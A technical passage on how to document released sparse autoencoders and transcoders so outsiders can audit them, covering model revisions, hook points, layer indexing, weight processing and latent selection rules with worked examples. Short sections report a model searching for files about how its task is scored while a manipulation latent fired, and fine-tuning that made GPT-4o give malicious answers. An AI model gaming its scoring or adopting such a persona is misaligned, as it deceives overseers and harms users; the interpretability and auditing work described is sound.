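# Documenting a released sparse dictionary so that outsiders can audit it

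## What a sparse dictionary is and what an outside reviewer needs from it

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, together with an encoder and a decoder that rewrite a vector from inside a neural network as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, train sparse dictionaries on language models to find out what a model represents at a chosen point in its computation. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some developers publish their dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models from Google, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Other developers keep their dictionaries in-house and cite findings from them as evidence about a model's safety.

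An outsider who wants to check such evidence starts, at best, with a file of numbers. The file specifies the dictionary's directions, but not which model they came from, where in that model to read activations, or how to prepare the input. A dictionary given the wrong input still returns numbers that look normal.

### Activations and the reason for decomposing them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of blocks. In the Qwen models above, that vector has between 2,048 and 5,120 coordinates. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck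 through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. The vectors a model computes along the way, in the residual stream or elsewhere, are called activations.

Reading an activation one coordinate at a time mostly fails. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. If only a few concepts are present on any one token, the activation is a sum of a few directions, and researchers can try to recover those directions by training a sparse dictionary.

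That explanation is disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition and that researchers can study neurons directly, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the model's neurons. It also reports that Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Gemma Scope papers, thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. If Cammarata is right, there is less reason to train new dictionaries, but the claims people have already made with existing ones would still need checking.

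### The encoder and the decoder

Both Gemma Scope papers write an SAE as two equations. For an activation x with n coordinates,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ (commonly ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) that sets most of the results to zero. The result f(x) has M entries, with M much larger than n; in *Qwen-Scope* the ratio is 16 or 64. Each entry corresponds to one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by its entry in f(x), to give the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping the number of active latents small. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept that the model may or may not represent. Many other papers use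 "feature" for both.

A case with two coordinates and three latents is small enough to do by hand. Let the decoder columns be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and let the rows of the encoder be the same three vectors. Every encoder bias is −0.5, the decoder bias is zero, and σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Take x = (3, 2). The encoder's products are 3, 2 and −3.4. Adding the bias gives 2.5, 1.5 and −3.9, and ReLU leaves f(x) = (2.5, 1.5, 0). The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 1.5). Each coordinate falls short by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The same steps for four tokens give:

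| Activation x | Latents f(x) | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Squared distance of x from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| (3, 2) | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.50 | 10.25 |
| (−3, −4) | (0, 0, 4.5) | (−2.7, −3.6) | 0.25 | 28.25 |

The mean of the four activations is (0.5, 0).

### Other types of dictionary

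An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. The other types also have an encoder and a decoder but differ in their inputs and target outputs. A transcoder takes the input of a model component, usually an MLP, and predicts that component's output. Some transcoders, including many in *Gemma Scope 2*, add a "skip" matrix that maps the input directly to the output, so the latents need only account for what a linear map misses. A crosscoder takes activations from several places, such as several layers or several models, and reconstructs all of them. A cross-layer transcoder takes the MLP inputs of several layers and predicts those layers' MLP outputs.

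A reviewer has to know the dictionary's type first, because the type determines which vector to compare the output with. Someone who scores a transcoder as if it were an SAE compares its prediction of the MLP's output with the MLP's input, and will wrongly conclude that the dictionary is broken.

### L0, FVU and delta loss

Releases usually report three numbers. The first, L0, is the mean number of latents active on a token. In the table, the tokens have 1, 1, 2 and 1 active latents, so L0 is 5/4 = 1.25. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries have an L0 of 50 or 100 and widths from 32K to 128K latents.

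The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of the activations the reconstruction misses. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) defines it as the summed squared reconstruction error divided by the summed squared distance of the activations from their own mean. In the table, that is 1.25/45, or about 0.028. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always returned the mean would score 1. For a transcoder, both sums use the target instead of the input.

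Delta loss is the rise in the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) when x̂ replaces the real activation and the model predicts the same text again. If the loss went from 2.40 to 2.46, delta loss would be 0.06. The small example has no delta loss because it doesn't involve a model. Delta loss can differ even when FVU is similar. Lieberum and colleagues found FVU roughly comparable across the places where they trained SAEs, but delta loss was consistently higher in the residual stream than at the attention and MLP outputs. They conjecture that even a small error in the residual stream does harm because all later computation depends on it, whereas one layer's output is only a small part of that stream.

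Good scores do not show that the latents match anything the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test in which three of four kinds of SAE reached a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 0.33 but recovered almost none of the true features.

### Running, reproducing and retraining

A release is auditable to the extent that someone without the developer's code, staff or servers can carry out a check and tell whether it succeeded. Reviewers may want to run the dictionary as the developer ran it, reproduce the reported numbers, or retrain it. A release may allow one of these but not another. A reviewer who has only the weights can't do any of them reliably, because even if they guess the missing details correctly, they can't confirm it.

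Running a dictionary means feeding in a text and getting the same latents, with the same values, that its developer would have got. To do this, a reviewer needs the exact revision of the model, the hook point (the place in the computation to read from), any scaling of the input, the tokens that the developer skipped, the function σ with its parameters, and the layout and number format of the files. Suppose the developer of the small example published both matrices and all the biases but did not record σ, and a reviewer assumed a rule that keeps only the largest latent on each token. The code would run without an error, but the third token would lose its second latent, L0 would fall to 1, and FVU would rise from 0.028 to 0.111.

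To reproduce the reported numbers, a reviewer needs all of that plus a record of the measurement: which text, how many sequences of what length, which tokens the average leaves out, which formula, and which software versions. Both Gemma Scope papers report metrics computed on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with padding and the start and end markers masked out. Such choices can affect the metrics more than the differences between dictionaries do. In the small example, the fourth token supplies 28.25 of the 45 in the denominator of the FVU. Leaving it out and recomputing the mean raises the FVU from 0.028 to 0.136 with no change to the weights. The effect can be larger in practice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports, for the same SAEs on a vision model, a total FVU of 0.013 and a second version of the measure, "content FVU", of 0.343. A reviewer who got 0.34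 where the release card listed 0.013 would not know whether the dictionary, the loading code or the formula caused the difference.

Some research groups already keep records good enough for an outside reviewer. The code for *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) pins the revision of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library in its experiments. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) comes with scripts that rebuild its figures and tables, and with hashes that let a reader confirm that regenerated data are identical to the original.

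To retrain a dictionary, a reviewer needs access to the model, the training text and its order, the number of tokens, the loss and its settings, the starting weights, the random seed and the training code. Retraining can also be expensive. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations for the whole collection, and used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Few reviewers could repeat the whole collection, though retraining a single small dictionary would take less compute and storage.

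Even with complete records, it may be unrealistic to expect retraining to reproduce the same dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs that differed in their seed and found that only about 29% of latents in the standard setting had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A retraining run is therefore better judged by whether it reaches similar scores and whether it recovers the particular latent that an argument depends on.

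A release can let outsiders retrain a model or dictionary without letting them run the original, or the reverse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a release of language models rather than dictionaries, has 48 runs with public recipes and evaluation outputs but no public weights, so an outsider can retrain those models but cannot run the originals. The *Gemma Scope* dictionaries have open weights, so outsiders can run them. They cannot retrain them, however, because the training text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Google's Gemma 1, which Google has not published.

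### A claim about an unsafe latent

A developer may argue that a latent tracks an unsafe behaviour, as Anthropic did in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests. Its staff chose latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, sampled transcripts from training, and flagged those on which a latent's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored while a "strategic manipulation" latent was active.

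A sceptical outsider would want to know whether that latent also fires on innocent file searches, or on fiction about schemers. Anthropic's staff had the same worry and removed clusters of transcripts in which the model was only reading or writing about the concept. To test this independently, the outsider has to run the dictionary on new text. According to the card, the SAE sits on a middle layer, about two thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model from post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and the analyses used a variety of early versions. That is enough to follow the argument, but a reviewer would need the block number, the identity of the snapshot and access to its activations.

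An outsider needs even more information to check a claim about causes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars. This fine-tuning makes the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Among 2.1 million latents they found one, "#10", that they call a toxic persona. Its activation rises after the bad fine-tuning. Adding its direction to the model's activations produces misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, and subtracting it suppresses them in the fine-tuned models. To check this, an outsider would need the dictionary, the layer, the 44 test prompts, the grader that scores the answers, and the strength of the intervention. The researchers tuned that strength for each latent so that no more than 10% of answers became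 incoherent.

A smaller problem is that the name can mislead. The "10" is the latent's rank in a list ordered by how much each latent's activation rose, averaged over nine fine-tuned models, not its column number in W_dec. Someone with only the weights would look up column 10 and examine an unrelated latent.

Outsiders can at least look for the same phenomenon in open models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), which the website Neuronpedia lists under Andy Arditi's name, partly replicated the result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and released the SAEs. For one of them, Neuronpedia lists the file path, the hook name (blocks.7.hook_resid_post, the residual stream after block 7), the architecture, the number of latents (131,072) and the number format. An outsider can begin to run the dictionary with this information. The results would be evidence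 about whether persona latents exist in models of this kind, but only a test on GPT-4o can show whether its latent #10 does what OpenAI's researchers say.

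## Naming the exact model and the exact activation

A hook name such as `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` identifies a place in a computation, but the vector a reviewer finds there depends on the model's weights and the input text. A release must therefore identify both the model's exact files and the vector. Software catches few mistakes in either. SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading dictionaries, works with any tensor (array of numbers) that has the right number of coordinates. The example code in its documentation passes a tensor of random numbers with width 2,304 to a Gemma Scope dictionary, which returns latents.

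### What a model's name leaves open

The name "Llama 3.1 8B" can refer to at least two sets of weights. Meta publishes a base model, trained to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests in a conversation. On Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, the base model is `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B` and the tuned one adds the suffix `-Instruct`. Qwen3 names put the suffix on the base model instead, so `Qwen/Qwen3-1.7B` is instruction-tuned and `Qwen/Qwen3-1.7B-Base` is the base model. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is instruction-tuned.

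The words "base model" can mislead too. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the dictionaries in `google/gemma-scope-2-1b-it`, where `-it` stands for instruction-tuned, but describes them as trained on activations of "the base model". "Base" may only mean the model before the paper's own fine-tuning, but a reader who took the word in its usual sense would load the wrong weights. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 as "trained on base Gemma 2". The 2 is Gemma Scope's version number, and the dictionaries were trained on activations from Gemma 3.

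Releasers sometimes give the wrong model or layer themselves. On the Hugging Face page for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues name that model as the source of the dictionaries' input activations, but an example sentence further down gives `gemma-v3-270m-pt`, the pretrained version of the smallest model. The loading example uses layer 12, but the set covers only four layers, which appear to be 9, 17, 22 and 29, judging by the depths on the page and the lists in the paper. Layer 12 fits the 270M and 12B models, so the text was probably copied from another model's page. The page also doesn't give the Gemma model's revision, so readers have only the names to identify it.

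### Pinning a model with a commit hash

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository. Every saved change creates a commit, and Git gives the commit a 40-character hash computed from the files and their history. If anyone edits a file, the new commit has a different hash. The loading functions in Hugging Face's Transformers library accept this hash as the `revision`:

```python
repo = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B"
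commit = "<40-character commit hash>"

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    repo, revision=commit, dtype=torch.bfloat16)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(repo, revision=commit)
```

Without the `revision` argument, the library downloads whatever is on the repository's main branch that day, so two people who run the same line a year apart can get different files.

The releaser should take the hash from the machine that computed the training activations. The website shows the latest commit, which may be newer than the one the dictionary was trained on. The library's local cache stores each download in a folder named after its commit, so the right hash is usually still on disk.

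A revision can also be a tag or a branch, and sometimes the branch name gives information that the repository name doesn't. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published 154 training checkpoints for each of its Pythia models and stored them as branches with names such as `step3000`. The name "Pythia-160M" alone doesn't show whether a dictionary applies to the finished model or to one from early in training. The branch name identifies the checkpoint, but a repository's owner can move a branch to new files, so the release also needs the commit hash.

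A commit hash is only useful while the repository exists, but a SHA-256 checksum of each weight file lets a reviewer confirm that a copy from elsewhere is identical. The dictionary's own files and the library versions need pinning in the same way, as part of packaging.

### Tokenizer, chat template and precision

The tokenizer turns text into the token numbers that the model reads. It is usually in the model's repository, so one hash identifies both. If the releaser loaded the tokenizer from another repository, the release needs to include that repository's name and hash too.

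Chat models also need a chat template, a short program stored with the tokenizer that joins a list of messages into one string and marks where each turn starts and ends. Developers sometimes correct a template without changing the weights. The template that comes with Llama 3.2's instruction-tuned models inserts the current date, so the same question gives different tokens on different days. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran Qwen3-1.7B with `enable_thinking=False`, a template option that suppresses the model's reasoning trace. A reviewer who left that option at its default would read activations from a different prompt. The safest record is the template's revision, every option, and the token numbers for one example conversation.

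Precision affects the activations directly. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it represents only even numbers. Such rounding can switch a latent near its threshold on or off. Quantization, which stores the weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, changes the model more. The closest evidence on its effects comes from pruning, which sets some weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the attention and MLP weights from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. SAEs trained on the original models still worked on the pruned ones, though slightly worse than SAEs trained on the pruned models. Their experiments covered only pruning, so a reviewer who has only enough memory for a 4-bit copy should first compare its scores with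 those of the full model.

### Using a base-model dictionary on a tuned model

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so people often apply one made for a base model to the tuned version of that model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies Gemma Scope dictionaries made for the base Gemma 2 9B to all 42 layers of the instruction-tuned version, and cites earlier tests to justify this.

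Reuse mostly worked in those tests, which date from 2024. On the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, an SAE for the base model gave a delta loss of 0.10, against 0.08 for an SAE trained on the tuned model, although it explained 61% of the variance instead of 69%. Reuse clearly failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where delta loss was 6.99 with the base model's SAE and 0.06 with the tuned model's own. Tuning had changed Gemma's weights by an unusually large amount. Both comparisons excluded activations with very large norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at start-of-text markers and line breaks. With those tokens included, the base SAE explained only 32% of the variance on Mistral. Training it on the tuned model for another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the original run, raised that to 65%.

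Newer tests suggest that how well a base model's SAE works in the instruction-tuned version depends on the layer's depth. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions and inserted both sets into the tuned model at six layers. From layer 1 to layer 23, the base and tuned SAEs had almost the same effect on the model's loss. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the tuned SAE when the model was responding to instructions.

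Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, also found the largest effect in a late layer of one model. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B through five rounds on text written by the previous round's model. A control model got the same amount of training on real text. An SAE trained on the original Pythia model became steadily less accurate on the synthetic-text model than on the control. In Gemma, the gap varied strongly with depth and was largest at layer 19, the latest of the three layers tested. Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, reached 2.13 times the control's. Ordinary instruction tuning is not meant to damage a model in this way, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chat models.

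In the same experiment, fine-tuning the old SAE on each new model mostly closed the gap in reconstruction. On Pythia, classifiers that could use all the latents also recovered, but those limited to the top few still did worse than on the control. The information was still in the dictionary but had spread over more latents.

A two-coordinate case shows how this can happen. A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) writes the activation (5, 0) as 5 times the first direction. Rotate the directions to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the same activation becomes 3 times the first minus 4 times the second:

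3 × (0.6, 0.8) − 4 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (5, 0)

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but a concept that one coefficient used to capture now takes two. Gupte and colleagues make this argument for a linear autoencoder, which has no rule for selecting latents, so their argument shows only that such a change can happen without making reconstruction worse. Their results for single latents in Gemma were mixed.

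A low FVU on the tuned model is weak evidence that the labels from the base model's dictionary still apply. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports an FVU of about 0.003 for Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on the medical model MedGemma-4B, using 100 medical and 100 general prompts. A few massive activations can make the total FVU look that small. Delta loss and a comparison with a dictionary trained on MedGemma itself would be more informative.

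A releaser who expects people to study the tuned model can train the dictionary on activations from both the base and tuned models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) compared SAEs trained on base, tuned and mixed activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The mixed SAE explained 76.3% of the variance at layer 27 and 82.7% at layer 31, compared with 76.0% and 81.5% for the tuned model's own SAE. These layers are near the end of the model's 32 blocks, where reuse was weakest in the other experiments.

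For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionaries instead. Each dictionary for an instruction-tuned model starts with the weights of its base-model counterpart and trains further on conversations. The user prompts come from the public datasets oasst1 (from OpenAssistant) and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the corresponding Gemma model wrote the replies. McDougall and colleagues report that starting from the base-model dictionary speeds up training and allows direct comparison between the two. Latent 500 in one should often resemble latent 500 in the other, but given the Pythia result, a reviewer should check before reusing a label. The release card for such a dictionary needs to list two model revisions, one for the original training and one for the fine-tuning.

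If the releaser did neither, the card should name the model the dictionary was trained on and list any other model separately, with its own scores at each layer. The same applies within a single company's work. For the Claude Mythos Preview findings, an outsider would want the SAE's scores on each early version that Anthropic's staff analysed.

### The vectors inside one block

Even with the right weights, "layer 7" can mean many vectors. A block in Gemma 3 copies the residual stream and rescales the copy with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Each attention head computes an output from this copy. The block concatenates these outputs, and the matrix W_O maps the result back to the width of the stream. A second RMSNorm rescales the mapped vector, and the block adds it to the stream. The block then applies an RMSNorm,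 the MLP and another RMSNorm, and adds that result to the stream too.

| Vector in block 7 | Where Hugging Face's Gemma 3 code has it | Gemma Scope 2 dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | input of `layers[7]` | |
| Joined head outputs, before W_O | input of `self_attn.o_proj` | attention SAE |
| Attention output after W_O | output of `self_attn` | |
| The same after RMSNorm | output of `post_attention_layernorm` | |
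| Stream between attention and MLP | input of `pre_feedforward_layernorm` | |
| MLP input after RMSNorm | output of `pre_feedforward_layernorm` | transcoder input |
| MLP output before RMSNorm | output of `mlp` | |
| MLP output after RMSNorm | output of `post_feedforward_layernorm` | MLP SAE |
| Stream after the block | output of `layers[7]` | residual SAE |

McDougall and colleagues set a good example for other releases in how they describe their three SAE sites. The attention SAEs read the concatenated outputs of all heads before W_O and before RMSNorm. The MLP SAEs read the output after RMSNorm, and the residual SAEs read the stream after the MLP. They also state that layer 0 is the first block after the embedding. With these details, a reviewer can find each vector in any software.

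A short label wouldn't be enough to identify the activation. The attention SAEs are in a folder named `attn_out` and use the joined head outputs before W_O, but in TransformerLens, a library that names a model's internal vectors, `hook_attn_out` is the vector after W_O. In Gemma 3 4B, the vector has 2,048 coordinates before W_O and 2,560 after, so a reviewer who confused the two would get an error. In Llama 3.1 8B, both have 4,096 coordinates, so the code would run despite the mistake. The MLP output has the same width before and after RMSNorm in every Gemma 3 model, so confusing those two would never produce an error.

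A transcoder's card needs to list two sites, the input and the target. McDougall and colleagues place the input just after the RMSNorm that precedes the MLP. They describe the target as the MLP's output, which in Gemma 3 could mean the vector before or after the RMSNorm that follows the MLP. A card can remove this ambiguity by naming the module for each site.

Module names don't always carry over to another model family. In Hugging Face's Llama code, `post_attention_layernorm` is the norm before the MLP, and the block has no norm on the attention output. In Pythia, attention and the MLP both take the residual stream at the start of the block as input, so there is no residual stream between them.

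### One vector, several numbers

The stream after block 7 is the stream before block 8, because nothing happens to it in between. That gives the vector two correct TransformerLens names, and other conventions add more:

| Convention | The stream after the eighth block |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` or `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` |
| Hugging Face module, Llama or Qwen3 | output of `model.layers[7]` |
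| Hugging Face list of hidden states | `hidden_states[8]` |
| EleutherAI's `sparsify` library | `layers.7` (`h.7` for GPT-2) |
| Counting from 1, as in the *Qwen-Scope* table | layer 8 |

Each block's output has an index in `hidden_states` one higher than its module index, because entry 0 holds the token embeddings from before the first block. A reviewer who wants the output of `layers.7` but reads `hidden_states[7]` gets the output of `layers.6`. The results can still look reasonable because the vector has the right width and a block usually changes the residual stream only a little.

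Qwen3-1.7B has 28 blocks, so its list has 29 entries. Kazei notes that the last one, entry 28, is the final block's output after the model's final norm, whereas the SAE takes the stream before that norm as input. Kazei's experiments with the SAE therefore used a hook on the model instead of the saved list.

Counting layers from 1 causes a similar problem. The *Qwen-Scope* table lists layers 1–28 for Qwen3-1.7B. If a reviewer puts those numbers into TransformerLens names, which start at 0, layer 28 fails because `blocks.28` doesn't exist, but layers 1 to 27 load and read one block too late. A label such as "layer 8, residual stream" also doesn't specify whether the vector comes before or after the block.

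*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, an older page of SAELens documentation, asks the user for a hook name and a separate layer number and warns that they must match. Because the two fields can conflict, a release card should state which has priority. The card can prevent most mismatches by giving the full hook name, the library it belongs to, and a description in words, such as "the residual stream after the eighth of 28 blocks".

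### Weight processing in TransformerLens

A reviewer can have the right commit and hook name and still read a different vector. The standard TransformerLens loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, rewrites the model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse. The rewritten model makes the same predictions, apart from small rounding differences, but some of its activations are different.

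One step folds the layer norm into the next layer. Layer norm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and adds a learned bias. Take the vector (3, 2), a gain of (2, 0.5) and no bias. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the vector becomes (1, −1) before the gain and (2, −0.5) after it. If the next layer's weights include the row (1, 2), the output for that row is 2 − 1 = 1. Folding removes the gain from the norm and multiplies it into the row, which becomes (2, 1). The norm now returns (1, −1) and the row's output is still 1, but a transcoder that reads the vector between the norm and the next layer gets (1, −1) instead of (2, −0.5).

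Unlike folding, the centring step changes the residual stream. Layer norm subtracts the mean anyway, so TransformerLens can remove the mean from everything the model writes to the stream without affecting later layers. For example, centring turns the vector (3, 2) into (0.5, −0.5), and layer norm maps both to (1, −1).

Centring can change which latents are active, as the small dictionary from the previous section shows. On (3, 2), the dictionary gave f(x) = (2.5, 1.5, 0). On the centred activation, (0.5, −0.5), the encoder's products are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1. Adding the bias of −0.5 gives 0, −1 and −0.4, so ReLU sets all three latents to zero. Both active latents have switched off, although the model's predictions are the same. In a real model, centring removes one direction out of hundreds or thousands, so the effect is usually much smaller.

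TransformerLens can also move the attention value bias into a later bias, which shifts the joined head outputs by a constant. It can also centre the output matrix, which changes the score of every possible next token by the same amount and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

The processing steps that apply depend on the model. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so centring the residual stream would change their predictions. TransformerLens skips that step for these models but can still fold the gain. The release card should give the loading function and the value of every processing option. If it gives only "loaded with TransformerLens", readers have to work out which options applied, and defaults can change between versions. For new dictionaries, `from_pretrained_no_processing` is the simpler choice, because its residual stream matches the one in Hugging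 Face's code.

If an older residual-stream dictionary was trained with centring on, a reviewer can still use the unprocessed model. They need to subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates from that activation before encoding it, then add the mean back to the reconstruction before returning it to the model.

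## Recording the architecture and the rule that selects active latents

The selection rule is the function σ in the encoder equation. It acts on the encoder scores, which are the entries of W_enc x + b_enc, one per latent. Outsiders can't tell from the weights which rule the developer used, because a ReLU dictionary and a TopK dictionary can contain the same four arrays (W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec) in the same shapes, so either file loads under either rule. *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes ReLU, TopK and gated dictionaries as legacy architectures and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU, but researchers still use many of the older releases.

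### Five selection rules

In this table, z_i is the encoder score of latent i.

| Rule | Value of latent i | What must ship besides weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z_i if positive, otherwise 0 | nothing |
| TopK | z_i if it is among the k largest scores on its token, otherwise 0 | k |
| BatchTopK, in training | z_i if it is among the n × k largest scores in a batch of n tokens, otherwise 0 | k, and the threshold θ for later use |
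| JumpReLU | z_i if it is above θ_i, otherwise 0 | a vector θ with one threshold per latent |
| Gated | a magnitude m_i if it and a separate gate score g_i are positive, otherwise 0 | a second set of encoder weights and biases |

A dictionary with four latents might have encoder scores of 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.5 on token A, and 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 on token B.

| Rule | Latents on A | Latents on B | L0 |
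|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0) | (0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0) | 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.7, 0, 0) | 2 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold 1.0 | (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2, A and B in one batch | (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |

TopK and JumpReLU give identical results on token A, and TopK and BatchTopK have the same L0. A reviewer who tested only one token, or compared only L0 with the release card, could miss that the loader was using the wrong rule.

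### ReLU and JumpReLU

ReLU needs no extra parameters, but it has a weakness that the other rules are meant to fix. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent whose score is high when its concept is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the concept is absent. ReLU lets these low positive scores through as false positives. Training can remove them by lowering the encoder bias, but this also shrinks the correct activations. To silence everything below 1.0 on token A, the bias would have to fall by 1.0, which would reduce the score of 2.0 to 1.0. Similarly, the small dictionary in the first section returned (2.5, 1.5) for the activation (3, 2) because its encoder biases were −0.5.

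JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it is above the latent's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each latent has its own threshold. McDougall and colleagues start all thresholds at 0.001 and learn them during training, so the release has to include the full vector of thresholds. If a loader omits them, it applies ReLU instead and the false positives return. With this error, token B in the example goes from no active latents to three. An auditor might see a "deception" latent fire on harmless text and blame the dictionary for a loading mistake.

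PyTorch, the library that most of this code uses, raises an error by default when a file contains an array that the loading code doesn't define. This would catch a threshold vector that the code left out, unless the code turns the check off or loads only the arrays it defines. The check doesn't cover the k of a TopK dictionary, because k is usually a single number in a settings file.

The card should also specify whether a latent is active when its score equals its threshold. Exact ties are more likely in a 16-bit format, and two loaders could treat them differently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the choice a matter of convention, which is reasonable for their mathematics.

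### Variants of TopK

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) defines TopK as keeping the k largest scores on each token and setting the rest to zero. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, applies ReLU first. The two versions differ only on tokens with fewer than k positive scores. With k = 4, one of token A's latents would be −0.5 under the first definition and 0 under the second.

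*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) also uses the name TopK but ranks scores by absolute value. If token A's last score were −1.5 and k were 2, ordinary TopK would give (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0) and the absolute-value rule would give (2.0, 0, 0, −1.5). In the paper, ReLU can also follow the selection, which would leave (2.0, 0, 0, 0). The card therefore needs to include the formula as well as the name.

The search for the largest scores may also be approximate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their TopK dictionaries with a fast approximate search because it gave similar results to the exact one. The two searches can still select different latents on some tokens, so a releaser who uses an approximate search should name the function.

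### BatchTopK and the fixed threshold

TopK activates the same number of latents on every token, however simple or complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposes fixing the average over a batch instead. With two tokens and k = 2, the rule keeps the four largest scores in the batch (2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8), so token A gets three latents and token B gets one. In one of the paper's dictionaries, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly start-of-text markers.

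The drawback is that a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. If the batch contains B and a second copy of B, the four largest scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so B keeps two latents. If B shares the batch with a token whose scores are 3.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.9, B keeps none. B's activation and the weights are the same in both cases. A reviewer couldn't reproduce a claim about B without knowing which tokens the developer had processed with it.

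Bussmann and colleagues avoid this by switching to a fixed threshold after training. They run the batch rule on a number of batches, record the smallest positive activation that survives in each, and average these values:

θ = average over batches of (smallest positive activation kept in the batch)

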